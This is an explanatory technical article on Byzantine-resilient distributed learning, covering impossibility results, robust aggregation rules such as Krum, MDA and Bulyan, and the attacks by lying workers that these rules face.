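# Byzantine-resilient learning when all honest users draw data from the same distribution

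## The learning problem and what counts as resisting Byzantine users

Byzantine-resilient learning is the study of how to train one model among many participants when some may send false information. Each participant, or user (also called a worker, client or node), computes from the data it holds how the model should change, and a central server combines what the users send. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) gives two reasons to train this way. An engineer may split a dataset across machines to finish sooner, or the data may come from many different contributors to begin with. In both cases, a user's machine may crash or miscompute, or the user may lie. Computer scientists have called such unrestricted faults Byzantine since Leslie Lamport and colleagues wrote about them in 1982.

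The main positive result applies when all honest users draw their data from the same distribution. If honest users are a majority, have enough data and communicate in synchronous rounds, training can reach a point where the gradient of the loss is arbitrarily close to zero, despite the Byzantine users. The exact guarantee and its limits depend on the details of the training procedure.

### One round of training

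A model is a vector $\theta$ of $d$ numbers, its parameters. For a data point $x$, a loss $q(\theta, x)$ measures how badly the model does on that point. The data points come from an unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the aim is a low population loss, the expected loss over that distribution:

$$Q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[q(\theta, x)].$$

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, give the standard setting, with $n$ users who talk only to a trusted server. Round $t$ of distributed stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then goes like this:

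1. The server broadcasts the current parameters $\theta_t$ to every user.
2. Each user $i$ picks some of its data points at random and computes the gradient of the loss on them, a vector $g_t^{(i)}$ that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. The server averages the $n$ vectors.
4. The server moves the parameters a small way against the average: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma_t \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_t^{(i)}$, where $\gamma_t$ is the learning rate.

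The procedure is stochastic because a few data points give only a rough estimate of the true gradient $\nabla Q(\theta_t)$. The usual assumption is that an honest user's vector equals the true gradient plus an error with mean zero and expected squared length at most $\sigma^2$, a bound called the gradient noise. Averaging $n$ independent honest vectors divides the variance by $n$, which is why averaging is the standard choice when all users are honest.

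Data are homogeneous when every honest user's data points are independent draws from the same $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, a user holds a finite number $m$ of points, its local dataset size, and can compute exactly only the empirical loss, which is the average loss over those points. Alistarh and colleagues let each user draw one fresh sample per round, so the noise is new each time. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), each machine instead keeps a fixed dataset and returns the gradient of its own empirical loss, which differs somewhat from $\nabla Q$ in the same way every round.

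### Why the target is a small gradient

When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), learning can aim for the global minimum, its lowest point. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and finding the global minimum of one may be NP-hard even when all users are honest. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore aim for a stationary point, a parameter vector where the gradient is zero or nearly zero.

One more assumption makes this attainable. The loss is $L$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. It follows that when the server steps along any vector $R$,

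$$Q(\theta - \gamma R) \le Q(\theta) - \gamma \langle \nabla Q(\theta), R\rangle + \tfrac{L}{2}\gamma^2 \|R\|^2.$$

Suppose $R$ is the exact gradient and $\gamma = 1/L$. Each step then lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla Q(\theta)\|^2 / 2L$. The loss can't fall below its minimum $Q^*$, so the gradients can't all be large: over $T$ rounds, the average of $\|\nabla Q(\theta_t)\|^2$ is at most $2L\,(Q(\theta_1) - Q^*)/T$. Gradient noise adds a term to this bound, and a smaller learning rate shrinks that term. This kind of argument bounds the average over all rounds but not the value at the last one, so the algorithm that Farhadkhani and colleagues analyse returns one of its $T$ parameter vectors at random.

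Their definition of success has the same shape. A learning algorithm has $(f, \varepsilon)$-resilience if, despite up to $f$ Byzantine users, the server outputs a $\hat\theta$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla Q(\hat\theta)\|^2\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the expectation runs over the algorithm's randomness. They call an algorithm optimally resilient if it achieves this for every $f < n/2$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$. Note that $\varepsilon$ bounds the *squared* norm, so a target of $\delta$ for the gradient norm itself corresponds to $\varepsilon = \delta^2$.

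This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because a stationary point need not be a minimum. The function $\cos\theta$ is smooth and has a minimum, but its gradient is also zero at $\theta = 0$, where the loss is highest. Ordinary SGD has the same limitation, though in practice noise tends to move it away from such maxima. The definition also allows Byzantine users to influence *which* stationary point training reaches. Two stationary points of a neural network can behave very differently, so an algorithm can satisfy the definition and still return a poor model.

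### What a Byzantine user may do

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) gives Byzantine users about as much power as possible. They can send any vector, they know the server's rule and the vectors the honest users send, and they can coordinate. The server is given an upper limit $f$ on their number but not their identities. Byzantine behavior need not be malicious, and the paper also mentions stalled processes and biased data samples as causes. The model assumes that the server can be trusted.

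Some researchers have thought it too pessimistic to assume that Byzantine users can send arbitrary vectors, especially where trusted organisations own the machines. A person who can only type false data into an app seems to have far less freedom. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) argue in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that the gap is smaller than it looks. They study personalised learning, in which each user keeps its own model alongside the shared one. If the losses are convex and every user who supplies enough data ends up with the personal model it wanted, then for any gradient attack that converges, some false dataset moves the shared model to almost the same place. Deep networks generally fail the second condition, though the result extends to retraining a network's last layer. The dispute matters less for guarantees that a defence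 works, because the gradient of a false dataset is one of the vectors a Byzantine user may send. Any defence that works against arbitrary vectors therefore also works against false data.

### One liar controls an average

Plain averaging gives no protection whatever. Let $U$ be the vector that a single Byzantine user, number $n$, would like the server to use. It sends

$$V_n = n\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} V_i,$$

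and the average of all $n$ vectors is exactly $U$. Take ten users and a single parameter. Nine honest users report a gradient of 1, the tenth reports −19, and the average is −1, so the server now walks uphill at the pace at which it should have walked down. In the smoothness inequality above, the term $\langle \nabla Q, R\rangle$ has changed sign, and with a small learning rate the loss rises every round.

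Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every linear combination with non-zero weights, so weighting the users unequally doesn't help. The server could give a Byzantine user a weight of zero, but it would first have to know which user is Byzantine.

The formula assumes that the attacker sees everyone else's vectors before sending its own, but an attacker can manage with much less information. In the equivalence paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues describe one that looks at how far the shared model moved in the previous round, subtracts its own contribution, and uses the remainder to forecast what the others will send next. They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, with ten honest users who held 6,000 images each and one attacker who wanted every 0 read as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on through 9. The attack succeeded when a squared-distance penalty tied the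 personal models to the shared one, which makes the shared model an average of the personal ones. It failed when they used the plain distance instead, which caps the pull of any one user at a fixed size. Robust aggregation rules, which replace the average, also aim to limit individual influence.

### Why no rule survives when half the users lie

Some rules work better than averaging, but they all fail once half the users are Byzantine. Suppose $n$ is even and $f = n/2$, and split the users into two equal groups. Let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$ and consider two possible worlds.

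In the first world, camp A is honest, and its data come from a normal distribution with mean $-K$ and variance 1. Camp B is Byzantine, and its members act as honest users would if their data had mean $+K$. In the second world, camp B is honest and has data with mean $+K$, while camp A is Byzantine and acts as if its data had mean $-K$. The server receives the same messages with the same probabilities in both worlds, so whatever the server does, its output $\hat\theta$ has the same distribution in both.

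The true gradient at $\hat\theta$ is $\hat\theta + K$ in the first world and $\hat\theta - K$ in the second. The two squares add up to

$$(\hat\theta + K)^2 + (\hat\theta - K)^2 = 2\hat\theta^2 + 2K^2 \ge 2K^2,$$

so in at least one of the worlds the expected squared gradient is $K^2$ or more. Since $K$ can be any number, no $\varepsilon$ is safe. If $f$ is larger than $n/2$, the surplus liars can send zeros in both worlds and the argument goes through unchanged.

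Each world meets the other conditions of the guarantee. The honest users share one distribution, the loss is smooth, and the gradient noise is 1. The argument holds however much data the honest users have and however many rounds the server runs. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for false data in personalised learning, also with half the users at −1 and half at +1. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) gives an older version for deterministic algorithms, in which $\varepsilon$ is the distance from the output to the minimiser instead of a squared gradient. There, two users have minimisers more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so no single output lies within $\varepsilon$ of both.

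The argument requires that the server have no information besides the messages. If the server also had a small sample of clean data, or knew that one particular user was honest, it could tell the two worlds apart.

When fewer than half of the users are Byzantine, the symmetry breaks without any such help. If there were no gradient noise, the honest users, at least $n - f$ of them, would all send the same vector, and the server could find it by majority vote because at most $f$ users are Byzantine. In practice, honest users' gradients are noisy, so their vectors differ, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from what a Byzantine minority can do within that spread.

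### The central claim and its four conditions

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) states that homogeneous learning can resist poisoning when a majority of users are honest, provided that each user can supply enough data drawn independently from the same distribution. The first version of the survey, titled *SoK*, restricts this claim to synchronous networks. It also defines success for non-convex losses as reaching a point where the gradient of the honest users' loss has norm at most $\delta$, for any $\delta > 0$.

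The survey does not prove this claim but cites four earlier works, so the claim depends on their theorems. The survey also does not quantify "sufficiently large". The claim is secondary to the survey's main message, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues raise it largely to argue that real users' data are not homogeneous. The claim is still a fair summary of what is possible under its own assumptions, and it has four conditions.

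The two-worlds argument shows that every aggregation rule needs an *honest majority* ($f < n/2$) unless the server has some other trusted information.

When all honest users draw data from the same distribution, their gradients estimate the same vector and differ only because of sampling noise. They can reduce this noise by averaging over a batch of data points, which, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, divides its typical size by the square root of the batch size. When honest users have different distributions, some of their disagreement remains however much data they average, and Byzantine users can hide false gradients in it. The fraction of Byzantine users that can be tolerated may also be smaller. According to *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), resilience is in general impossible unless $f/n < 1/(2 + B^2)$, where $B$ measures how strongly the honest users' gradients spread apart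 as the overall gradient grows. This limit is the familiar one half when $B = 0$ and falls to one third when $B = 1$.

With enough data, a user's sample closely represents the distribution it came from. The gradient of the empirical loss on a user's $m$ data points typically differs from $\nabla Q$ by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, and reusing those points doesn't reduce the difference. Two honest users with small datasets can therefore appear to have different distributions even when they share the same one.

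*Synchrony* means that message delay has a known bound, so the server can tell when a round is over. A user whose vector has not arrived by the deadline is faulty, and in the protocol of Blanchard and colleagues the server replaces the missing vector with a zero vector. Without such a bound, a silent user may just be slow, and fewer Byzantine users can be tolerated. For asynchronous training without a trusted server, *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) gives $n \ge 3f + 1$ as the best possible resilience.

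### Two settings where the same distribution is plausible

The clearest case is a single corpus that an operator deals out at random to many machines. If every machine draws from the whole corpus, uniformly and with replacement, the condition holds exactly, $\mathcal{D}$ is the uniform distribution over the corpus, and the population loss is the average loss over the corpus. If the operator instead shuffles the corpus and gives each machine a separate share, the draws are no longer strictly independent, but the difference is slight for a large corpus. Byzantine users in this setting are broken or hijacked computers. The operator owns the data and could check a machine's work by repeating it. Blanchard and colleagues argue against doing this routinely, because having every machine process the same sample defeats the purpose of dividing the work.

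The other case is a few hundred identical sensors, with the same calibration, that measure the same kind of event under the same conditions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues contrast sensor data with user-written text mainly because an owner can audit sensors, but sensors of one make are also much more likely than people to share a distribution. Even so, thermometers on the sunny and shaded sides of a building don't share one, and a heatwave that reaches all of them makes their readings dependent, so a hundred readings contain less information than a hundred independent draws.

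## Robust aggregation rules in place of the average

Since honest gradients are noisy, the server needs a rule that tolerates small differences between them and still limits the effect of a few false vectors. In each round, the server receives vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$. A robust aggregation rule is a function $F(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ that replaces their average and leaves the rest of the round unchanged.

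We can compare the rules on an example where three honest users send the numbers 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two Byzantine users both send 100. The honest average is 1.0, but the average of all five numbers is 40.6.

### Medians and trimmed means

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the ordinary median separately in each of the $d$ coordinates. Writing $[x]_k$ for the $k$-th coordinate of $x$,

$$[F]_k = \mathrm{median}\big([x_1]_k, \dots, [x_n]_k\big).$$

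In the example, the coordinate-wise median is 1.1, and it would still be 1.1 if the Byzantine users sent a million. As long as $f < n/2$, at least one honest value lies at or below the median and at least one lies at or above it, so every coordinate of the output stays within the range of the honest values. Computing the median takes $O(dn)$ time, the same order as averaging.

The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* drops the $f$ smallest and the $f$ largest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. If $[x]_{k,(j)}$ is the $j$-th smallest value in coordinate $k$, then

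$$[F]_k = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f} [x]_{k,(j)}.$$

With five users and $f = 2$, trimming leaves only the middle value, so the result is again 1.1. With 25 users and $f = 5$, the server would average 15 values per coordinate, which removes more noise than taking the median. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the running time as $O(dn \log n)$, since the server has to sort the values in each coordinate.

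The *geometric median* treats each vector as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to the received vectors:

$$F \in \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^n \|z - x_i\|.$$

The geometric median minimizes the sum of distances to the users' vectors. Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the plain average. Without the square, each vector pulls on the solution with the same force however far away it is, so a Byzantine user gains nothing by sending a more extreme vector. In one dimension the geometric median is just the median, which is 1.1 in the example. In higher dimensions it has no closed formula, and computing it to accuracy $\epsilon$ takes $O(dn + d\epsilon^{-2})$ time. The trimmed mean requires knowing $f$, but neither median does.

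### Krum and minimum-diameter averaging

Another approach looks for vectors that agree with one another. Blanchard and colleagues first consider picking the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This works against one Byzantine user but not against two. Suppose three honest users send numbers that average 1, and two Byzantine users send 100 and 25.75. The average of all five numbers is then 25.75. Since the average minimises the sum of squared distances, the server picks 25.75. In general, all but one of the Byzantine users can move the average wherever they like, and the last one can send a vector equal to it.

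Their own rule, *Krum*, ignores distant vectors. Let $N_i$ be the $n - f - 2$ vectors closest to $x_i$, leaving out $x_i$ itself. The server computes a score for every user,

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|x_i - x_j\|^2,$$

and uses the vector with the lowest score. It needs the distance between every pair of vectors and must sort those distances, at a cost of $O(n^2(d + \log n))$.

Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$, so the example has too few users. With $n = 5$ and $f = 2$, each score counts only one neighbour. The two Byzantine users are each other's nearest neighbour at distance zero, so they have the best possible score and the server uses their value, 100. Farhadkhani and colleagues fix this with Krum*, a variant that counts $n - f - 1$ neighbours. There are at most $f - 1$ other Byzantine users, so at least $n - 2f$ of a Byzantine user's counted neighbours are honest, and it can't score well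 if it is far from them. Krum* works for any $f < n/2$ and returns 1.0 in the example.

*Minimum-diameter averaging* (MDA) looks for the tightest group of $n - f$ vectors and averages it:

$$S^* \in \arg\min_{|S| = n-f}\; \max_{i,j \in S} \|x_i - x_j\|, \qquad F = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in S^*} x_i.$$

The three numbers closest together in the example are the honest ones, so MDA also returns 1.0. But MDA has to compare $\binom{n}{f}$ groups, and if $f$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, this number grows exponentially with the number of users. For 25 users it is about 53,000 when $f = 5$ and 4.5 million when $f = 11$, which a computer can manage. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) gives the case of 57 users with $f = 27$. That makes about $1.4 \cdot 10^{16}$ groups, and a server that checked a billion per second would need more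 than five months for one aggregation.

### Small lies do more damage than large ones

Sending 100 is a poor attack on any of these rules. Suppose the two Byzantine users send 1.24 instead, just outside the honest range.

| Rule | Both send 100 | Both send 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 40.6 | 1.10 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Geometric median | 1.1 | 1.1 |
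| Krum* | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| MDA | 1.0 | 1.19 |

Krum* now returns the false value. Each Byzantine user is at distance zero from the other Byzantine user and 0.14 from an honest one, which gives a score of 0.0196. The lowest honest score is 0.02, for the user at 1.0. MDA fails in a similar way, because 1.1, 1.24 and 1.24 are closer together than the three honest values. The plain average does slightly better than every robust rule in this column (it is 1.096 before rounding).

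All the errors in the last column are about as large as the differences between honest users. If the honest numbers had been ten times closer together, the Byzantine users would have had to keep their numbers ten times closer to the honest ones to fool Krum* or MDA. This suggests measuring a rule by its worst error *relative to the honest spread*.

### Two robustness coefficients

For a set $S$ of users, let $\bar{x}_S$ be the average of their vectors. Farhadkhani and colleagues measure the spread by the diameter, which is the largest distance between two vectors in the set. A rule has coefficient $\lambda$ if, for all vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and every set $S$ of $n - f$ users,

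$$\|F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S\| \le \lambda \max_{i,j \in S}\|x_i - x_j\|.$$

The inequality has to hold for every set of $n - f$ users because the server doesn't know which users are honest.

Allouah and colleagues use the variance in place of the diameter. A rule has coefficient $\kappa$ if, again for all vectors and every such $S$,

$$\|F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2.$$

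A bound in terms of the variance is more demanding than one in terms of the diameter. If nineteen of twenty honest users send 0 and one sends 1, the diameter is 1, as large as if they had split ten to ten, but the variance is only about 0.05, so the variance bound allows much less error. The variance is never more than half the squared diameter, so any rule with coefficient $\kappa$ also satisfies the $\lambda$ inequality with $\lambda = \sqrt{\kappa/2}$.

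Under both definitions, if all honest users send the same vector, the right-hand side is zero and the rule must return that vector exactly, as a majority vote would. Averaging fails this test, and so do some rules that look reasonable. Comparative gradient elimination, for instance, averages the $n - f$ shortest vectors, on the theory that attackers send long ones. If three honest users send 1 and two Byzantine users send 0, the server keeps 0, 0 and 1 and returns 1/3 instead of 1. The right-hand side is zero however large $\lambda$ is, so the rule violates the bound.

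### How good a rule can possibly be

The same check limits the accuracy of every rule. Suppose $n = 25$, $f = 11$, and 14 users send 0 while the other 11 send 1. The honest users may be exactly the 14 who sent 0, in which case the server must return 0 to pass the check. But they may instead be the 11 who sent 1 and three of those who sent 0. Their values then have average $11/14 \approx 0.79$ and diameter 1, so the server's answer of 0 is off by 0.79 diameters. The server can't avoid this error because it receives the same numbers in both cases.

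For general $n$ and $f$, the argument gives

$$\lambda \ge \frac{f}{n-f} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

With 25 users, the limit on $\lambda$ is 0.25 for $f = 5$ and 0.79 for $f = 11$. The limit on $\kappa$ rises much faster, from 0.33 to 3.67, and grows in proportion to $n$ when the honest users have a majority of only one. In the example with 11 ones and three zeros, the honest users mostly agree, so their variance is small, but the server must still choose zero.

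MDA has $\lambda = 2f/(n-f)$, which is within a factor of two of the limit and equals 0.5 for $f = 5$ and 1.57 for $f = 11$. The group MDA keeps and the honest group both have $n - f$ members, more than half the users, so they share at least one member and differ in at most $f$ members each. MDA keeps the group with the smallest diameter, so the kept group's diameter is no larger than the honest group's. Every kept vector and every honest vector is therefore within one honest diameter of the shared member's vector, so a kept vector is at most two honest diameters from any honest vector. Replacing at most $f$ of the $n - f$ honest vectors with vectors at most this far away moves the average by at most $2f/(n-f)$ honest diameters.

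The table gives the proven coefficients of all five rules, where $r = f/(n-2f)$ and $\Delta = \min(2\sqrt{n-f}, \sqrt{d})$. The numbers are for $n = 25$ and a model with at least 80 parameters, so $\Delta = 2\sqrt{n-f}$.

| Rule | $\lambda$ | $f = 5$ | $f = 11$ | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-f}$ | 0.25 | 0.79 | $r$ |
| MDA | $\frac{2f}{n-f}$ | 0.50 | 1.57 | not given |
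| Geometric median | $1 + \frac{n-f}{\sqrt{n(n-2f)}}$ | 2.03 | 2.62 | $4(1+r)^2$ |
| Krum* | $1 + \sqrt{\frac{n-f}{n-2f}}$ | 2.15 | 3.16 | $6(1+r)$ |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | $\frac{f}{n-f}\Delta$ | 2.24 | 5.88 | $6r(1+r)$ |
| Coordinate-wise median | $\frac{n}{2(n-f)}\Delta$ | 5.59 | 6.68 | $4(1+r)^2$ |

The entries in the $\lambda$ columns are proven upper bounds on the error, which a better proof can lower, so they do not reliably rank the rules. For example, the coordinate-wise median's $\lambda$ of 5.59 comes from bounding the error in each coordinate separately and then adding up the bounds. The later analysis by Allouah and colleagues removes the dependence on dimension, and its $\kappa$ of 7.11 converts to a $\lambda$ of 1.89, about a third of the tabulated value. The same conversion lowers the trimmed mean's $\lambda$ from 2.24 to 1.15. In one dimension, where $\Delta = 1$,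 the trimmed mean attains the limit $f/(n-f)$ exactly, so no rule can do better there.

As Byzantine users become rarer, $r$ and the trimmed mean's $\kappa$ both go to zero, but the $\kappa$ values of Krum and the two medians stay above a fixed constant. A better proof could not remove this difference. For example, suppose 12 honest users send −1, 12 send +1, and a single Byzantine user also sends +1. The honest average is 0. The median, which equals the geometric median in one dimension, is +1, and Krum* also returns +1, so one user in 25 has caused an error of one standard deviation. The trimmed mean with $f = 1$ drops one value at each end and returns 1/23, about 0.04. The weakness of Krum and the medians matters most when honest users have different data, and nearest-neighbour mixing, an averaging step applied beforehand, can reduce it.

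### A close vector can still be far off in one coordinate

Both coefficients measure error as Euclidean distance, which in a large model can be small even when the error in one coordinate is large. Suppose that two honest gradients typically differ by $\delta$ in each of their $d$ coordinates, so the distance between them is $\delta\sqrt{d}$. A Byzantine user can copy the honest average in every coordinate but one, and deviate by about $\delta\sqrt{d}$ in that one. Distance alone does not distinguish its vector from an honest one, but with a million parameters, the deviation is a thousand times the normal disagreement in that coordinate.

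El Mhamdi and colleagues turn this into an attack. Every Byzantine user sends

$$B = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} x_i + \gamma E,$$

where $E$ is 1 in the attacked coordinate and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma$ is the largest number for which the rule still selects $B$. They estimate that $\gamma$ can grow like $\sqrt{d}$ for MDA. For Krum there is an extra factor that increases with $f$, because identical false vectors improve each other's scores. The attacker doesn't need to see the honest gradients either. It can estimate the average from data of its own and then add $\gamma E$.

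Training may still converge under this attack, and the paper doesn't dispute the convergence proofs. But one oversized coordinate, repeated over many rounds, can push the parameters into a region that normal training would rarely reach and where the model is useless. The definition of $(f, \varepsilon)$-resilience permits this outcome.

El Mhamdi and colleagues tried the attack on two image-recognition tasks, MNIST and the harder CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour photographs. Besides Krum and MDA, they tested the *medoid*, a substitute for the geometric median that needs less computation and returns whichever received vector has the smallest total distance to the others. On MNIST, 27 of 57 users attacked for the first 50 rounds and then stopped. Models trained with Krum and the medoid had not recovered after another 950 rounds. On CIFAR-10, 18 of 39 users attacked throughout. By round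 1,000, accuracy with Krum had dropped by 33%, and the medoid had failed to produce a useful model.

MDA withstood the attack in both tests, although in theory it is vulnerable too. The comparison with the other rules isn't quite fair. Because MDA requires so much computation, it was run with only 11 users, five of them Byzantine, and each user averaged over 256 images per round instead of 83 or 128. Larger batches bring the honest vectors closer together, which limits the attack. The paper also states that a single Byzantine user is enough to make such rules learn useless models, but the reported runs had between 5 and 27 Byzantine users.

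Whether these rules withstand an attack also depends on the learning rate. With 9 Byzantine users out of 39 on MNIST, Krum and the medoid failed at a learning rate of 1. They withstood the attack at 0.2, but training was needlessly slow.

The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean don't have this problem, since their output stays within the honest range in every coordinate. But they can be slightly wrong in all coordinates at once. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe the corresponding attack on rules that depend only on the largest coordinate difference, in which the Byzantine users shift every coordinate by the same small amount so that no single difference stands out.

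### Bulyan

Their remedy, *Bulyan*, uses distances to select vectors and then checks each coordinate separately. It can be built on Krum or another robust rule:

1. The server applies the base rule to the received vectors, moves the chosen vector to a selected set, and repeats this with the remaining vectors until it has selected $n - 2f$. If the base rule's output isn't itself one of the vectors, the server selects the one closest to it.
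2. In each coordinate, the server finds the median of the selected values and averages the $n - 4f$ values closest to that median.

Bulyan requires $n \ge 4f + 3$. The selected set then has at least $2f + 3$ members, of whom at most $f$ are Byzantine, so honest users have a majority in every coordinate. A vector with one extreme coordinate may pass the first step, but in the second step the server leaves that coordinate out because it is far from the median.

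Because of its stricter condition, Bulyan can tolerate only five Byzantine users out of 25, while Krum can tolerate eleven and MDA or the medians twelve. Bulyan therefore can't provide the central guarantee, which is supposed to hold for any honest majority. It also discards much of the honest users' work. In the paper's experiments with 39 users and $f = 9$, the server selects 21 vectors and then averages only three values per coordinate.

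Bulyan matched the accuracy of an average over honest users alone, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, while 9 of the 39 users ran the one-coordinate attack. When nobody attacked, it lost little accuracy compared with plain averaging after a fixed number of rounds, once each user averaged its gradient over about 24 images on MNIST or 36 on CIFAR-10. With Krum as the base rule, Bulyan takes $O(n^2 d)$ computation, the same order as Krum alone, because the server can reuse the pairwise distances.

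The paper proves that each coordinate of Bulyan's output is, on average, within $O(\sigma/\sqrt{d})$ of any honest user's value, which would remove the attacker's factor of $\sqrt{d}$. But the proof divides a bound on the whole vector by $\sqrt{d}$, which is valid only if the gradient noise is spread evenly over the coordinates. If most of the noise is in a few coordinates, honest users' values differ widely there, so a Byzantine user can deviate further in those coordinates.

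### Near-optimal rules from clustering

MDA has the best $\lambda$ in the table but takes too long with many users. Yi, You and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering*, get within a constant factor of the limit at a cost of $O(n^2 d)$. They start from the problem of finding the smallest ball that contains $n - f$ of the vectors. Solving it exactly is NP-hard, so they allow only the received vectors as centres. For each vector, the server finds the $n - f$ vectors closest to it (the vector itself included) and notes the distance to the farthest of them. It then takes the centre for which this distance is smallest and returns the average of the vectors around it. The resulting ball has at most twice the smallest possible radius, and

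$$\lambda = (2\sqrt{2} + 1)\,\frac{f}{n-f}.$$

In the scalar example with both Byzantine users at 1.24, this rule returns 1.0 because the ball around 1.0 has radius 0.1, while the ball around 1.24 needs radius 0.14 to include a third number. The attackers could send 1.19 instead, which would give them the smaller ball and move the output to 1.16.

A second version adds up squared distances instead of looking at the farthest vector. It chooses its centre as Krum* does, but returns the average of the neighbourhood rather than the centre alone. This change makes its $\kappa$ shrink when Byzantine users are rare, unlike Krum's. The proven $\kappa$ is $6r(1+r)$, the same as for the trimmed mean. Yi and colleagues prefer their rule because the trimmed mean discards $2f$ values in every coordinate, but $\kappa$ doesn't show an advantage.

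They also describe MDA as the only earlier rule to match the limit on $\lambda$ up to a constant. This is true if one constant has to serve for every $f < n/2$. Otherwise an averaged form of Krum* has a good claim too. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that if the server averages the $n - f$ vectors with the lowest scores, then

$$\lambda = \frac{f}{n-f}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{n-f}{n-2f}}\right).$$

For 25 users, this formula gives 0.54 with $f = 5$ and 2.48 with $f = 11$, while the formula for the smallest-ball rule gives 0.96 and 3.01. The two are equal when $(n-f)/(n-2f) = 8$, so the smallest-ball rule has the better guarantee only when more than $7/15$ of the users, about 47%, may be Byzantine.

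There is also a limit to what any rule can achieve. For the earlier numbers 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.24 and 1.24, MDA's answer of 1.19 is exactly right if the honest users sent 1.1, 1.24 and 1.24, but bad if they sent 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Yi and colleagues make the same point with two pictures of 11 vectors, in which the vectors from four Byzantine users lie either among the honest ones or around their edge. Without labels the two pictures are identical, so a rule that improves on the average in one must do worse in the other.

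Their solution is to let users choose between two updates in each round. The server computes one from the vectors inside a tight cluster and one from those outside it, then sends both resulting models to the users, who test them on fresh data and vote. The server must offer only two candidates, because with three or more the honest vote could split and a Byzantine minority could win. They tested this on a handwriting dataset with 62 classes of characters, where 14 of 35 users were Byzantine and all users drew from the same distribution. The two versions with voting kept at least 62% and 61% accuracy under all six attacks, while the next best rule, centered clipping, fell to 20%. Most of this gain may come from the vote, but the results with 14 Byzantine users don't show how the clustering rules perform without it. The scheme requires an extra exchange of messages in every round and enough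 data for honest users to judge which model is better.

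## How sampling noise gives a dishonest minority room to bias training

A robust aggregation rule keeps its error below some multiple of the spread among honest gradients. That spread remains even when honest users share a distribution, because each honest gradient contains new sampling noise in every round. Byzantine users can therefore push the result slightly in the same direction each round, and no one can tell from a single round whether the push came from them or from chance.

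### The median with 25 users

Suppose the model has one parameter, the true gradient is $g > 0$, and each honest user reports $g$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The server uses the median of $n = 25$ reports, which is the 13th lowest. The Byzantine users want to stop the descent, so they all report very low values.

With $f = 5$, they fill the five lowest places, and the 13th lowest report is the 8th lowest of the 20 honest ones. On average, this value is about $0.31\sigma$ below $g$. With $f = 11$, the median is the second lowest of 14 honest reports, about $1.2\sigma$ below $g$. The trimmed mean does slightly worse:

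| Byzantine users | Report that becomes the median | Bias of the median | Bias of the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12th lowest of 24 honest | $0.05\sigma$ | $0.08\sigma$ |
| 5 | 8th lowest of 20 honest | $0.31\sigma$ | $0.40\sigma$ |
| 8 | 5th lowest of 17 honest | $0.62\sigma$ | $0.72\sigma$ |
| 11 | 2nd lowest of 14 honest | $1.21\sigma$ | $1.27\sigma$ |
| 12 | lowest of 13 honest | $1.67\sigma$ | $1.67\sigma$ |

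Dishonest users can lower the median or the trimmed mean the most by sending very low reports, because raising a report never lowers either one. For the median, any report below the result has the same effect, so they can be less conspicuous by staying among the lower honest values.

With five liars, the server's average step is proportional to $g - 0.31\sigma$. While $g$ is large, this bias only slows training. Once $g$ falls to $0.31\sigma$, the average step is zero. If the loss is quadratic, the parameter then hovers around a point where the squared gradient is about $0.10\sigma^2$, or $1.46\sigma^2$ with eleven liars. On a long slope gentler than $0.31\sigma$, the server would drift uphill.

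More rounds don't remove the bias. The average of 20 honest reports has a random error of about $0.22\sigma$, not much smaller than the bias, but random errors mostly cancel across rounds. Over 100 rounds at nearly the same gradient, they add up to about $2.2\sigma$, while the bias adds up to $31\sigma$. A smaller learning rate only makes the parameter fluctuate less around the wrong point. Adding users doesn't remove the bias either if the Byzantine share stays the same. With very many users, the bias is $0.32\sigma$ at a share of 20% and $1.24\sigma$ at 44%. Larger batches reduce the bias by reducing $\sigma$, but halving it takes four times as much data per round.

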